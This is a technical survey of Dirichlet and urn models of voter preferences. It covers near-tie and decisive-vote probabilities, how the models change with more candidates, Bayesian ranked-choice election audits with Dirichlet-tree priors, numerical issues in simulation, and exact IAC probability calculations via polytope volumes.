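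Three of the six rankings place A above B, and the other three place B above A. Adding the gamma numbers in each group, as for first choices, shows that in a large electorate the share x preferring A to B follows Beta(3α, 3α), with density

f(x) = [Γ(6α) / Γ(3α)²] × [x(1 − x)]^(3α−1).

A near-tie happens when x is between 49.5% and 50.5%. The density f barely changes over this narrow band, so the probability of a near-tie is about f(1/2)/100. At α = 1, f(1/2) is 120/4 × 1/16 = 1.875, so about 1.9% of head-to-head results are near-ties.

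| α | Density at an even split | Chance of a near-tie | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.4% | 86 points |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1% | 50 points |
| 1 | 1.88 | 1.9% | 28 points |
| 2 | 2.71 | 2.7% | 20 points |
| 10 | 6.15 | 6% | 9 points |
| 30 | 10.69 | 11% | 5 points |

At α = 1/3 every head-to-head share is equally likely. Below that value the density is lowest at an even split and highest at the two ends. The distribution of first-choice shares is flat at α = 1/2, so at α = 0.4 the head-to-head shares cluster around the middle while the first-choice shares are still concentrated near the edges.

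Near-ties become more common only slowly as α rises. When α is at least 1, their frequency is roughly 2% times the square root of α, so quadrupling α roughly doubles the frequency of near-ties. Raising α from 0.5 to 2 makes landslides 170 times rarer but only about doubles near-ties, from 1.3% to 2.7%.

These figures are for one pair of candidates. An election with three candidates has three pairs, so the average number of near-ties per election is three times as high, or 0.056 at α = 1. Some near-ties don't affect the result, such as one between two candidates who both lose heavily to the third.

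### Near-ties under impartial culture

Under impartial culture, each voter independently prefers A to B with probability one half. With n voters, the standard deviation of the margin, as a fraction of the electorate, is then 1/√n. That is 3.2 percentage points with 1,001 voters and 0.3 points with 100,001, so near-ties go from fairly common to almost universal as the electorate grows.

| Voters | Near-ties at α = 1 | Near-ties at α = 30 | Near-ties under IC |
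|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 1.9% | 10% | 25% |
| 10,001 | 1.9% | 11% | 68% |
| 100,001 | 1.9% | 11% | 99.8% |

McCune and Wilson call IC elections extremely close and regard the model as a "worst-case" environment, in which unusual outcomes are relatively likely. This description fits large electorates, but in a committee of 11 the median IC margin is three votes, or 27 percentage points. That is about the same as the margin in a typical head-to-head result in a large electorate at α = 1.

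### How large α must be to resemble impartial culture

Because of the correlation between voters, a finite α multiplies the IC variance of a ranking's count by (A + n)/(A + 1). The same factor applies to first-choice and head-to-head shares. For an expected share q, which is 1/2 for a head-to-head comparison, 1/3 for first choices and 1/6 for a single ranking, the variance is

q(1 − q)(A + n) / (n(A + 1)).

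The shared draw contributes q(1 − q)/(A + 1) to this variance, and sampling contributes A/n times as much. IC has only sampling noise, so a finite α resembles it only when A is much larger than n. With 1,001 voters, A equals n at α ≈ 167, and even then the variance is about twice its IC value.

McCune and Wilson list results for finite values of α up to 30. Majorities almost never occur at α = 30, so by that measure it is hard to tell from IC. But A is only 180, well below their 1,001 voters, and the head-to-head share has a standard deviation of 4.0 points, against 1.6 under IC, so near-ties are less than half as common. With 100,001 voters, the gap would be wider, because the standard deviation would be about 3.7 points at α = 30 and 0.16 under IC.

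The order in which a study takes its limits therefore matters. If α is fixed and the electorate grows, percentage margins converge to the distribution given by Beta(3α, 3α). If α goes to infinity first, percentage margins keep shrinking as the electorate grows. Raising α after the electorate has gone to infinity also pushes the shares towards an even split, so both orders give the same final result. They differ before that point, most clearly in how fast exact ties disappear.

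### Exact ties and decisive votes

With 1,000 voters, A and B tie exactly with probability 2.5% under IC and 0.19% at α = 1. With a million voters, the chances are about 1 in 1,250 under IC and 1 in 533,000 at α = 1. Under IC, the likely vote counts for A span a range proportional to √n, so any one count near the middle has a probability of order 1/√n. At a fixed α, the range is proportional to n, so each likely count has a probability of order 1/n, and the chance of a tie is about f(1/2)/n.

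The last vote is decisive when the other voters are exactly tied. *Three Stories about the Chance of Casting a Pivotal Vote* (Usher, 2011) compares voting with abstaining. Since a coin toss settles ties, the chance that voting changes the result is half the chance of a tie. Voting-power research usually compares a vote for A with a vote for B, which doubles the figure. The probabilities below also compare a vote for A with a vote for B.

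The 1/n result goes back to I. J. Good and Lawrence Mayer's *Estimating the Efficacy of a Vote* (1975) and Chamberlain and Rothschild's *A note on the probability of casting a decisive vote* (1981). Gelman, Katz and Bafumi explain in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004) that both papers treat votes as binomial, with an uncertain probability p of voting for A. Except in small electorates, the distribution of the vote share then barely depends on n. The argument needs only a smooth density that is positive at an even split, and the Dirichlet family is one case.

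IC avoids this result by fixing p at exactly one half, but a small change in p greatly changes its conclusions. Usher considers a million voters who each choose the left party with probability 0.50, which gives a chance of a tie just under 0.1 per cent. If the probability is 0.51 instead, the expected result is 20 standard deviations away from a tie, and the chance falls to about 10⁻⁹⁰. Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui (2016), in *Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote*, credit Chamberlain and Rothschild with observing that impartial anonymous culture (IAC) has no such discontinuity around a tied election.

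Ord (2023), in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, traces two incompatible estimates to the narrow peak of the vote distribution. John Banzhaf placed the peak exactly at 50% and obtained a chance of order 1/√n. Jason Brennan placed it at 50.5% and obtained about 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹ for an electorate the size of the 2004 US presidential election's. Letting the peak fall anywhere between 40% and 60% gives a chance near 1/n.

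Ord also derives a lower bound by assuming only that the distribution of the vote share has one peak. At least one side of the 50% line then does not contain the peak, and on that side the density cannot fall as it approaches the centre. The density at the centre is therefore lowest when the probability on that side is spread evenly over its n/2 possible counts. Each side has a total probability of at least u, the underdog's chance of winning, so the probability of a decisive vote is at least 2u/n.

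In the Dirichlet model neither candidate is the favourite before the draw, so u is one half and the bound is 1/n. The model meets this bound at α = 1/3, where the density is flat, and exceeds it at higher α. Below 1/3 the density has a peak at each end, so Ord's assumption fails, and at α = 0.1 the chance is 0.44/n. Ord considers such a two-peaked distribution very implausible as a belief before an election. This is a fair objection to using small α to forecast one contest, but not to using it to describe a collection of contests in which A is the clear favourite in some and B in others.

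Xia (2020) proved in *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* that under IC, for plurality, Borda, IRV and several other rules, the probability that k candidates tie for victory is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), wherever such a tie is possible. Each additional candidate in the tie lowers the probability by a factor of about √n under IC, and by a factor of about n at a fixed α. With 999 voters, all three candidates have exactly 333 first choices in about one election in 1,200 under IC, and in about one in 226,000 at α = 1.

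### The same contrast in voting power

Two rival measures of voting power correspond to these two models when voters choose between two options. The Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose had proposed in 1946, is the probability that a vote is decisive when every voter decides by tossing a fair coin. Le Breton and colleagues give it as approximately √(2/(πN)) for N voters under majority rule. The Shapley-Shubik index, published in 1954, comes from game theory, but Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that it is also the probability that a vote is decisive when one p is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and every voter then chooses the first option with probability p.

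This second model is IAC for two options. The number of supporters among the other N − 1 voters is equally likely to be anything from 0 to N − 1, so when N is odd, those voters tie with probability exactly 1/N. For 1,001 voters, the Banzhaf probability is 2.5% and the Shapley-Shubik probability is 0.1%.

A tie between two given candidates is almost twice as likely under three-candidate IAC as under two-option IAC, because the share of voters who prefer one to the other follows Beta(3, 3) instead of the flat Beta(1, 1). The three-candidate Dirichlet model matches two-option IAC for each pair when α = 1/3.

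The choice between 1/√n and 1/n affects how many votes each member of a federation should have. If a citizen's chance of deciding the vote within a country is proportional to 1/√n, equal power for all citizens requires national weights proportional to √n. Penrose therefore recommended that a nation of 400 million should have ten times as many votes in an international assembly as a nation of 4 million. If the chance is instead proportional to 1/n, the larger nation should have a hundred times as many. The right choice depends on whether large electorates produce closer percentage results, which can be checked against election returns.

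### Do margins shrink as electorates grow?

Le Breton and colleagues describe an early test by Penrose. If voters flip coins, D²/n averages 1 over many elections, where D is the difference between the two sides' votes and n is the number of voters. The average was much larger in the 26 US presidential elections that Penrose examined. He interpreted the excess as evidence that voters act in blocs, and used the average to estimate the blocs' size. In the Dirichlet model, the expected value of D²/n is (A + n)/(A + 1), which is about 143,000 at α = 1 with a million voters.

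Gelman and colleagues fitted the winner's distance from 50% as a power of the number of voters, using results from every US state in the presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. The exponent would be −0.5 if voters flipped coins, and 0 if the distribution of vote shares did not depend on electorate size. The best fit was −0.16. A hundredfold increase in voters would cut the typical margin to a tenth with an exponent of −0.5, but only to just under half with −0.16.

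They repeated the exercise with:

- elections to both chambers of US state legislatures from 1984 to 1990
- US House elections from 1896 to 1992
- US Senate elections from 1988 to 1996
- European national elections from 1950 to 1998

Gelman and colleagues excluded contests in which the loser received under 10% of the vote. All the fitted exponents were closer to 0 than to −0.5, and the researchers summarise the overall pattern as an exponent of about −0.1. This makes the chance of a decisive vote roughly proportional to n^(−0.9).

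Gelman and colleagues also took the presidential vote in each of the 435 congressional districts, shifted the results in every year so that the national average was 50%, and shuffled the districts at random into artificial states. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the coin-flip value, so large artificial states would have had much closer results than small ones. This suggests that real states don't follow that pattern because the districts within a state tend to lean the same way and national swings move them together.

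This evidence counts strongly against IC as a description of margins in large electorates, but it doesn't fully support a fixed α either. The Dirichlet model's exponent is close to −0.5 when n is far below A and practically zero when n is far above A, so no single α produces a steady, slow decline over a wide range of sizes. This is probably because the model gives every pair of voters the same correlation, however far apart they live. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) studies models that arrange voters in a tree and make their correlations depend on distance in the tree. In these models, margins shrink with size, but more slowly than 1/√n.

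The square-root rule still holds when votes are correlated only within small groups. Le Breton and colleagues divided the electorate into groups that vote independently of one another, where members of each group share a uniformly drawn probability of voting for a given candidate. If every group is a couple, partners' votes have a correlation of 1/3, but the chance of a decisive vote is still about 0.69/√N, compared with 0.80/√N for independent voters. The chance remains of order 1/√N for any fixed limit on group size. If instead the number of groups is fixed, so that shared influences extend across a constant fraction of the electorate as it grows, the order becomes 1/N.

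Records of extremely close elections support the same conclusion. *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote* (Mulligan and Hunter, 2003) counted votes cast for a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. These made up one in 89,000 votes in US congressional elections and one in 15,000 in state legislative elections, and one-vote margins were rarer in larger contests. In a two-candidate race with 100,000 voters, coin-flip voting would make this proportion about one in 400, while the head-to-head distribution at α = 1 would make it about one in 53,000. Actual contests vary in size, so this comparison only checks the order of magnitude, but the coin-flip figure is more than 200 times the congressional one.

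Results this close often lead to recounts or lawsuits, but Gelman and colleagues show that such disputes hardly change the probability that one vote is decisive. Suppose a disputed zone covers 200 possible vote counts, and a candidate's chance of winning the dispute rises from 0 to 1 across it. One extra vote then raises that chance by only 1/200 on average, but the result is 200 times as likely to fall in the zone as on one particular count, so the two effects roughly cancel.

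More recent work compares whole distributions of margins. In *Universal Statistics of Competition in Democratic Elections*, Pal, Kumar and Santhanam (2024) assembled results from 34 countries and calculated relative margins by dividing the gap between winner and runner-up by turnout. Their "Random Voting Model" is closer to the Dirichlet two-stage draw than to coin-flip voting. It gives each of three candidates a random weight between 0 and 1, then divides each weight by the total to get the candidate's probability of receiving a vote. All voters in the district choose using the same probabilities. In a large electorate, the resulting distribution of relative margins does not depend on turnout.

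After they divided each country's margins by their average, the distributions for 32 countries followed the model's curve. The exceptions were Belarus and Ethiopia, where earlier studies had questioned how elections were conducted. The model also reproduced the rescaled distributions of raw vote margins for electorates of very different sizes, including Indian polling booths with about a thousand electors and parliamentary constituencies with about a million. Santhanam (2025), in *Voter Turnouts Govern Key Electoral Statistics*, also reports that the distribution of scaled victory margins in Indian elections is the same at different scales. But dividing by the average removes any difference in the typical margin, so these comparisons would not show the slow decline that Gelman and colleagues found.

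## What changes when there are more than three candidates?

The majority and near-tie figures so far apply to three candidates. A fourth candidate raises the number of rankings, K = m!, from 6 to 24, and a fifth raises it to 120. If α stays the same, the total concentration A = Kα rises in proportion, so voters agree less often and elections get closer. This means the same α describes a different kind of electorate for each number of candidates.

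### Impartial anonymous culture with a larger field

The other candidates can follow a first choice in any order, so (m − 1)! rankings put a given candidate first. Adding up their gamma numbers shows that the first-choice shares follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameter (m − 1)!α for each candidate. Half of all rankings place A above B, so the share of voters who prefer A to B follows

Beta(m!α/2, m!α/2).

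At α = 1 with four candidates, the first-choice parameter is 3! = 6, and each candidate's share follows Beta(6, 18). By the coin argument, the probability that a given candidate's share exceeds one half equals the probability of getting fewer than six heads in 23 tosses, which is 44,552/8,388,608, or 0.53%. Any of the four could have the majority, so 2.1% of elections have a majority candidate, compared with 56% when there are three candidates. With five candidates, a share averages 20% with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. A majority is more than eight standard deviations above that average, so it practically never happens.

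The next table gives values at α = 1 in a large electorate. The last two columns refer to a single pair of candidates.

| Candidates | A | Chance that two voters agree | Chance of a majority candidate | Chance of a near-tie | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 28.6% | 56% | 1.9% | 28 points |
| 4 | 24 | 8.0% | 2.1% | 3.9% | 14 points |
| 5 | 120 | 1.7% | about 1 in 47 billion | 8.7% | 6 points |
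| 6 | 720 | 0.3% | effectively zero | 21% | 2.5 points |

Impartial anonymous culture (IAC) still makes every profile equally likely. But for A to have a majority among five candidates, the 24 rankings that put A first must together get more votes than the other 96. Some of those 24 rankings will have large shares of the vote and others small ones, and these differences mostly cancel out when the shares are added.

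IAC therefore gets closer to impartial culture (IC) as the number of candidates increases. With 1,001 voters, the standard deviation of a head-to-head margin under IAC is 38 percentage points with three candidates, 9.6 with five and 3.5 with seven. Under IC it is 3.2 points for any number of candidates. The two models are close only when A is well above the number of voters, so with a million voters it takes ten candidates to bring them about as close as seven do with 1,001.

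If a simulation keeps α fixed and a voting rule fails more often with five candidates than with three, the cause may be the larger field, the closer elections, or both.

### Holding the total concentration fixed

The alternative is to fix A and set α = A/m!. The correlation between two voters, 1/(A + 1), and the distribution of every head-to-head share, Beta(A/2, A/2), then stay the same as candidates are added. At A = 6, the value for three-candidate IAC, about 1.9% of head-to-head results are near-ties, however many candidates there are.

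Fixing A also makes the models for different numbers of candidates consistent with one another. Suppose a program draws a four-candidate election and then deletes D from every ballot. Four rankings collapse into A>B>C, because D could have stood in any of four places. The remaining election follows the three-candidate model with parameter 4α, and its total concentration is 6 × 4α = 24α, the same as before. Removing one candidate from the four-candidate model at A = 6 therefore gives the three-candidate model at A = 6, as long as voters keep the others in the same order. IAC lacks this property, since deleting a candidate from a four-candidate IAC election gives the three-candidate model at α = 4 instead of α = 1.

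Majorities still become rarer as candidates are added at a fixed A, because the average first-choice share is 1/m. Each candidate's first-choice parameter is A/m, so at A = 6 one candidate's share follows Beta(1.5, 4.5) with four candidates and Beta(1.2, 4.8) with five. Some candidate has a majority in 35% of elections with four candidates and 25% with five. This frequency falls towards 2.8% as the number of candidates grows without limit.

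There is also an intermediate choice, which is to fix the parameter of each candidate's first-choice share, so that A grows in proportion to m:

| Candidates | Majority at α = 1 | Majority with the first-choice parameter fixed at 2 | Majority at A = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 25% | 35% |
| 5 | almost never | 9.8% | 25% |

*How Should Candidates Be Weighted under Open-List Proportional Representation?* (Stolicki and Boratyn, 2026) models how a party's votes divide among the candidates on its list, so its categories are candidates instead of rankings. It compares fixing each candidate's parameter with fixing the total of the parameters. With a fixed parameter per candidate, the leaders' shares become more alike as the list gets longer. When all divisions of the vote are equally likely, the second candidate's expected share is 66% of the leader's on a list of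 ten and 81% on a list of a hundred. Stolicki and Boratyn object that a party can lengthen its list with people who will attract few votes, which should not narrow the gap between the leaders. With a fixed total, the ratios between the leaders' expected shares level off as the list grows.

But the evidence Stolicki and Boratyn discuss does not clearly favour a fixed total. Santo Fortunato and Claudio Castellano found in Italian, Polish and Finnish elections that a candidate's vote relative to the list average has the same distribution across lists. If that distribution doesn't depend on list length, it corresponds to a fixed parameter per candidate. Stolicki and Boratyn point out that the finding comes from pooled data, without a separate check on list length. They also see no reason for the concentration to be constant across countries, parties and elections, so they treat it as random.

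The case against a fixed α is stronger for rankings because the number of categories grows much faster with the number of candidates. Going from ten candidates to a hundred multiplies the number of candidate shares by 10, while going from just three candidates to five multiplies the number of rankings by 20.

Other random models need a similar adjustment. The Mallows model starts from a central ranking and gives each ranking a probability proportional to φ^d, where φ is between 0 and 1 and d is the minimum number of swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to reach it from the central ranking. At a fixed φ below 1, the expected number of swaps grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates, m, while the maximum grows with m². Voters therefore become more alike as candidates are added, the opposite of what happens at a fixed Dirichlet α. *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of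 Different Sizes* (Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues, 2025) uses a normalised version that holds the expected distance at a chosen fraction of its impartial culture value, m(m − 1)/4.

### Blocs of identical ballots

When there are many possible rankings, a fixed A limits how many of them appear among the ballots. With n voters, the expected number of fresh draws in the urn is about A × ln(1 + n/A), or 31 when A = 6 and n = 1,000. Every other voter copies an earlier ballot, so the electorate has at most about 31 distinct rankings on average. Doubling the number of voters adds only about four more.

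With few candidates, the blocs are hard to notice because few rankings are possible. At A = 6, 1,000 voters cast an average of 17.5 different rankings out of 24 with four candidates, 27.5 out of 120 with five, and 30.6 out of 720 with six. Under IAC with eight candidates, by contrast, 1,000 voters would cast about 976 different rankings.

The blocs also vary greatly in size. With A fixed at 6 and many candidates, the largest bloc averages about 27% of the electorate, while about six of the 31 rankings have a single supporter. The blocs' rankings are unrelated, so any two disagree on half of all pairs of candidates on average. Real voters with similar opinions might differ only on who should be sixth and seventh, but in the model such near-matches are no more likely than chance.

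*Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* uses the expected number of fresh draws as an upper bound on the expected number of different rankings. There can be fewer different rankings than fresh draws because a fresh draw may repeat a ranking already cast, but this seldom happens when m! is much larger than n. For A = 1 and 1,000 voters, the bound is 7.48, and an election the researchers generated with eight candidates contained seven different rankings. They describe such elections as fragmented, with several popular views and nothing in between. Many earlier studies had used this setting, and the researchers advise using it consciously.

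Raising A produces more blocs but also makes elections closer. Getting about 500 fresh draws among 1,000 voters requires an A of roughly 400, at which the median head-to-head margin in a large electorate is only 3.4 points. The Dirichlet model can't combine a wide variety of rankings with comfortable margins, because A controls both.

### The same problem in election audits

Election auditors face this choice too when they use a Dirichlet distribution to describe their uncertainty about ballots they have not seen. In a Bayesian ballot-polling audit, officials draw paper ballots at random, read them by hand and calculate the probability that the reported winner won. They keep drawing ballots until that probability passes a threshold such as 99%. The calculation needs a prior distribution over the ranking shares, and Everest, Blom and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Ranked Voting Elections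 with Dirichlet-Tree Models*, explain why the symmetric Dirichlet is a poor prior when there are many candidates.

A Dirichlet prior acts like α imaginary ballots for each ranking, or A in total. If k of n real ballots have a particular ranking, that ranking's expected share is (α + k)/(A + n), which is also the urn's probability that the next voter chooses it. The real ballots therefore have a weight of n/(A + n) in the estimate. San Francisco's 2007 mayoral election had 18 candidates, which allows 6.4 × 10¹⁵ complete rankings. At α = 1, a sample of 50 ballots would have a weight of about one part in 128 trillion, so it would barely change the estimate.

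Setting α near 1/K, so that A is about 1, goes too far the other way. The 50 ballots now have 98% of the weight, so rankings outside the sample get almost no probability. Everest and colleagues warn that this probably understates the uncertainty. In their simulated audits, the Dirichlet prior worked well for an Australian contest with five candidates, but for San Francisco it was too strong at every positive setting they tried.

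### Drawing a ballot choice by choice

Their solution is a Dirichlet-tree, a set of small Dirichlet distributions arranged as a sequence of choices. The first distribution divides the electorate by first choice. For each first choice, a separate distribution divides those voters by second choice, and so on down the ballot. Extra branches represent voters who stop ranking early. Samuel Dennis introduced this type of distribution in 1991 and Thomas Minka developed it in 1999, according to *Vectorized Bayesian Inference for Latent Dirichlet-Tree Allocation* (2026).

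If every branch starts with a weight of 1, the 18 first choices in San Francisco together start with 18 imaginary ballots. Each sampled ballot adds 1 to every branch along its path, so a sample of 50 real ballots outweighs the imaginary ones.

A Dirichlet tree is equivalent to an ordinary Dirichlet when the weight of each branch equals the total weight of the branches directly below it (Everest, Blom and colleagues, 2022, *Ballot-Polling Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections with a Dirichlet-Tree Model*). With five candidates and α = 1, the equivalent tree has a weight of 24 on each first choice, 6 on each second choice, 2 on each third and 1 on each fourth. The large weights at the top keep the first-choice shares close to 20% under IAC. If every weight is 1 and ballots are complete, all divisions of the first choices are equally likely. A candidate then has a majority of first choices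 in m/2^(m−1) of elections with m candidates, which is 75%, 50% and 31% for three, four and five candidates.

The tree also allows some rankings to be more alike than others. Take three candidates, weights of 1 and a first voter who casts A>B>C. The second voter puts A first with probability 1/2 and then B second with probability 2/3, so the chance of an identical ballot is 1/3. The chance of A>C>B is 1/6, and the other four rankings have a chance of 1/8 each. Under IAC, all five rankings that differ from the first ballot have the same chance, 1/7. In the tree, rankings count as similar only if they match from the top of the ballot down, so B>A>C is no more likely than C>B>A.

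Everest and colleagues tested several priors on ballots from 107 contests in Australia and the United States, with samples of up to 1,000 ballots. The Dirichlet with α = 1 did worse than the equal-weight tree in many contests and failed completely in some. Lowering α to 0.001 helped, but performance still varied between contests. They recommend using the tree with weights of 1 rather than tuning α for each election.

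Very strong tree priors can introduce bias even when they treat all candidates alike. In a simulated audit of the Australian seat of Ballina, raising the weight of such a prior from 1 to 100 moved the model's support from the true winner to another candidate. Fewer sampled ballots reach the lower branches, so a strong prior pulls later preferences towards an even split more than it does first choices. This hurts a candidate who needs transfers to win. Everest and colleagues saw the effect only at large weights.

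The tree does not guarantee a limit on the chance of certifying a wrong result. With weights of 1, the highest rate of wrong certification in the real contests was 31%, in very close races. The rate was 79% in an artificial ten-candidate contest designed to be difficult, with a margin of one ballot. Audits with such a guarantee were still missing for instant runoff elections without electronic records of individual ballots and for ranked elections that fill more than two seats, and the researchers hoped to fill both gaps.

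Later work has addressed both gaps by other methods. *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (Ek, Stark and colleagues, 2023) presents a risk-limiting audit that works without those electronic records. It tests hypotheses about the count and adjusts the weight given to each one based on the sample. For multi-seat elections, *STV Audit Graphs* (2026) cites a method by Michelle Blom and colleagues for three or more seats. CRAN, the main repository for R packages, has archived the package that implements the tree model because it depended on another archived package (CRAN, 2025).

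The ordinary Dirichlet is still used for polls. In *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls*, Rosenman and Liang (2026) use it to estimate each leading candidate's chance of winning from a sample of ranked preferences. Their default is a flat prior, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary ballot for each possible ranking. New York's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary had 13 candidates and let voters rank up to five, which allows 173,485 different ballots. With one imaginary ballot for each, the imaginary ballots would outnumber the 1,354 people in the poll they reanalyse by 128 to 1. One step in their method reduces the set of possible rankings.

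## How are these probabilities computed?

A program can simulate a Dirichlet election in two ways, but m! grows so quickly that only one is practical when there are many candidates.

The gamma recipe draws K gamma random numbers with shape α, divides each by their total to get the shares, and then draws n ballots from those shares. The urn recipe generates ballots one at a time. After i votes, the next voter gets a fresh random ranking with probability A/(A + i) and otherwise copies a randomly chosen earlier ballot.

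With three candidates, the gamma recipe takes less computation than the urn except in very small electorates. A program can draw six gamma numbers, then use five binomial numbers to get the six ballot counts without generating individual ballots. That makes eleven random numbers for an election of any size, while the urn needs at least one per voter.

With ten candidates, the gamma method needs 3,628,800 gamma draws, one for each possible ranking, even if only 20 people vote. With 20 candidates, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings, too many to store. The function *simulate_ordinal_results_from_dirichlet* in the R package pivotprobs has this limitation because it uses one parameter for each of the m! rankings of m candidates. The urn method doesn't need the full list of rankings. The code in prefsampling generates a new ranking by shuffling the candidates, and stores only the ballots already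 cast.

The alpha parameter in prefsampling is 1/A, so setting it to 1/m! gives impartial anonymous culture (IAC). The package's description of the steps incorrectly lists the chances of a fresh ranking and a copy as 1/(urn_size + 1) and 1/urn_size, which don't add up to 1. The chance of a copy should be urn_size/(urn_size + 1). The profile formula in the same documentation is correct, and the developers test the sampler's output against it.

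### Extreme values of α

VoteKit uses 10⁻¹⁰ for zero, just as it uses 10²⁰ for infinity. This is close enough for the model, since with 1,001 voters only about one election in 270 million would not be unanimous, but such a small value causes difficulties in the arithmetic.

At α = 10⁻¹⁰, a typical gamma number has about three billion zeros after the decimal point. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds anything below about 10⁻³²⁴ to zero, and only about 7 in 100 million gamma numbers with this shape are large enough to avoid that. A program that follows the gamma recipe literally will therefore almost always get six zeros and try to divide zero by zero. The same failure occurs in about 1% of elections at α = 0.001, but practically never at α = 0.01.

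Working with logarithms avoids this problem. If G has shape α + 1 and U is uniform between 0 and 1, then G × U^(1/α) has shape α, and its logarithm is ln G + (ln U)/α. The program subtracts the largest of the six logarithms from all of them before converting back, so at least one number is always 1. The urn recipe doesn't have the problem, because a tiny α only makes the chance of copying almost 1.

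Large α causes numerical problems in formulas rather than in sampling. The constant in the Dirichlet density contains Γ(6α), which is too large for double precision once 6α passes about 171, so a direct calculation fails at α = 30. Using the logarithm of the gamma function works at α = 30 but not at α = 10²⁰, where the logarithms are around 10²². Neighbouring double-precision numbers of that size are about four million apart, so rounding error makes the difference between two logarithms meaningless. Multiplying the urn's probabilities (α + k)/(6α + i) one by one still works.

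Rounding at α = 10²⁰ is harmless in the urn itself, because adding one ballot to a weight of 10²⁰ leaves the stored number unchanged, so the program simulates impartial culture (IC) exactly. But simulating IC doesn't require a large α in place of infinity. prefsampling's *Impartial Cultures* describes a function that gives each voter a random permutation of the candidates.

### Sampling error

If an event has probability p, its frequency in N simulated elections has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). With 100,000 elections, this is 0.16 percentage points at p = 50%, 0.14 points at 25% and 0.03 points at 1%. Halving the error takes four times as many elections.

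For rare events, the error is small in percentage points but large relative to the estimate. At α = 0.1, McCune and Wilson found 18 elections in which both losing candidates could show a reinforcement paradox. The standard error of that count is about 4, so a second run could easily have produced 12 or 25. If an event never occurs in 100,000 elections, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability is about 0.003%.

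### Counting profiles at α = 1

Under IAC, researchers can often compute a probability exactly instead of estimating it from samples. Every profile is equally likely, so the probability of an event is the number of profiles in which it occurs divided by the total number of profiles. Many events can be written as a few linear inequalities in the six counts. Together with the requirement that no count is negative, these inequalities define a polytope, a region with flat faces in any number of dimensions. The profiles in which the event occurs are the points in this region with whole-number coordinates. As the electorate grows, these points fill the region more finely, and the probability approaches the region's volume divided by the volume of the region containing all profiles.

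The Condorcet paradox is the standard example. A is the Condorcet winner when A beats B and A beats C, which in terms of shares means

p₁ + p₂ + p₅ > 1/2 and p₁ + p₂ + p₃ > 1/2.

In *Probability Calculations under the IAC Hypothesis*, Wilson and Pritchard eliminated p₆ and used a program to compute the volume of the region these inequalities define. The region has volume 1/384 and the whole simplex has volume 1/120, so A is the Condorcet winner with probability 120/384, or 5/16. B and C each have the same probability, so there is a Condorcet winner with probability 15/16 and a paradox with probability 1/16.

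We can get the same answer by hand using gamma numbers. Let X be the sum of the two gamma numbers for rankings with A first, and W the sum for the two with A last. Let Y be the gamma number for B>A>C and Z the one for C>A>B. We can compare these numbers directly instead of converting them to shares, because dividing them all by their total would not change which side of a comparison is larger. A beats B when X + Z > W + Y, and A beats C when X + Y > W + Z. Both hold exactly when X − W > |Y − Z|.

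At α = 1, the gap |Y − Z| is smaller than g with probability 1 − e^(−g), and the gap |X − W| has density ½(1 + g)e^(−g). The probability that |X − W| is the larger gap is therefore the integral of

½(1 + g)e^(−g) × (1 − e^(−g))

from zero to infinity, which is 5/8. X is larger than W half the time, so A is the Condorcet winner with probability 5/16.

For a finite electorate, Eugène Ehrhart's theory from the 1960s describes how the number of whole-number points grows as a polytope expands. The count is a quasi-polynomial, a fixed set of polynomials that take turns according to the remainder when n is divided by some period. All of them have the same leading coefficient, which is the volume. Schürmann, in *Exploiting Polyhedral Symmetries in Social Choice*, prints the quasi-polynomial for a Condorcet winner, which has one polynomial for odd n and one for even n. For odd n it simplifies to

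(n + 1)(n + 3)³(n + 5) / 384.

With three voters this gives 18 profiles in which A is the Condorcet winner, and so 54 in which some candidate is. The paradox occurs in the other two of the 56 profiles, one for each direction of the cycle. Three named voters can cast each of those two profiles in six ways, which gives the 12 cycles that Guilbaud counted among 216 cases. With 1,001 voters, the probability that A is the Condorcet winner differs from 5/16 by about one part in a million.

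The period can be much longer for other events. Wilson and Pritchard studied how often a group of voters could benefit by misreporting its preferences under the Borda count. They could assume a period of 2,520, but fitting all the polynomials would have taken 15,120 exact counts, so they computed only the volume, which gives a limiting probability of 132953/264600, or 50.2%.

McCune and Wilson calculated their results at α = 1 with Normaliz, a program that computes both counts and volumes. They found a 191/768 chance, or 24.9%, that an election is open to a reinforcement paradox. Their simulation produced 24,745 cases in 100,000, which is 125 fewer than expected and within one standard error. Two of their printed percentages appear to be misprints. For the version of the paradox that involves the loser of IRV's last round, they print 127/576 as 22.5%, although it equals 22.0%. Among elections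 without a majority candidate, they print 127/252 as 47.2%, although it equals 50.4%. Their simulated counts agree with the fractions.

### Reducing the number of dimensions

With four candidates, the polytope has 23 dimensions. Exact volumes are hard to compute in general when the dimension is not fixed (De Loera, Dutra and colleagues, 2011, *Software for Exact Integration of Polynomials over Polyhedra*). Programs such as Normaliz usually cut the polytope into simplices, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles, and can produce hundreds of billions of them.

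Schürmann groups rankings that always appear together in the inequalities. In the three-candidate example, the inequalities depend on the two rankings with A first only through the total number of voters who hold them. If that total is N, there are N + 1 ways to divide it between the two rankings, so the program can use the total alone if it weights each value of N by N + 1. This replaces a volume in many dimensions with the integral of a polynomial in fewer dimensions.

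For four candidates, grouping reduces the Condorcet problem from 24 variables to 8. The program LattE integrale then took a few seconds to find that a Condorcet winner exists with probability 1717/2048, or 84%. Its calculation with 24 variables had not finished after several weeks. In *The computation of generalized Ehrhart series in Normaliz* (Bruns and Söger, 2012), calculating how often plurality voting elects the Condorcet winner took 218 hours with all 24 variables and less than 6 hours with 13 grouped ones. Grouping cut the time for another problem, comparing plurality with a runoff between the top two, from 175 hours to 18 seconds.

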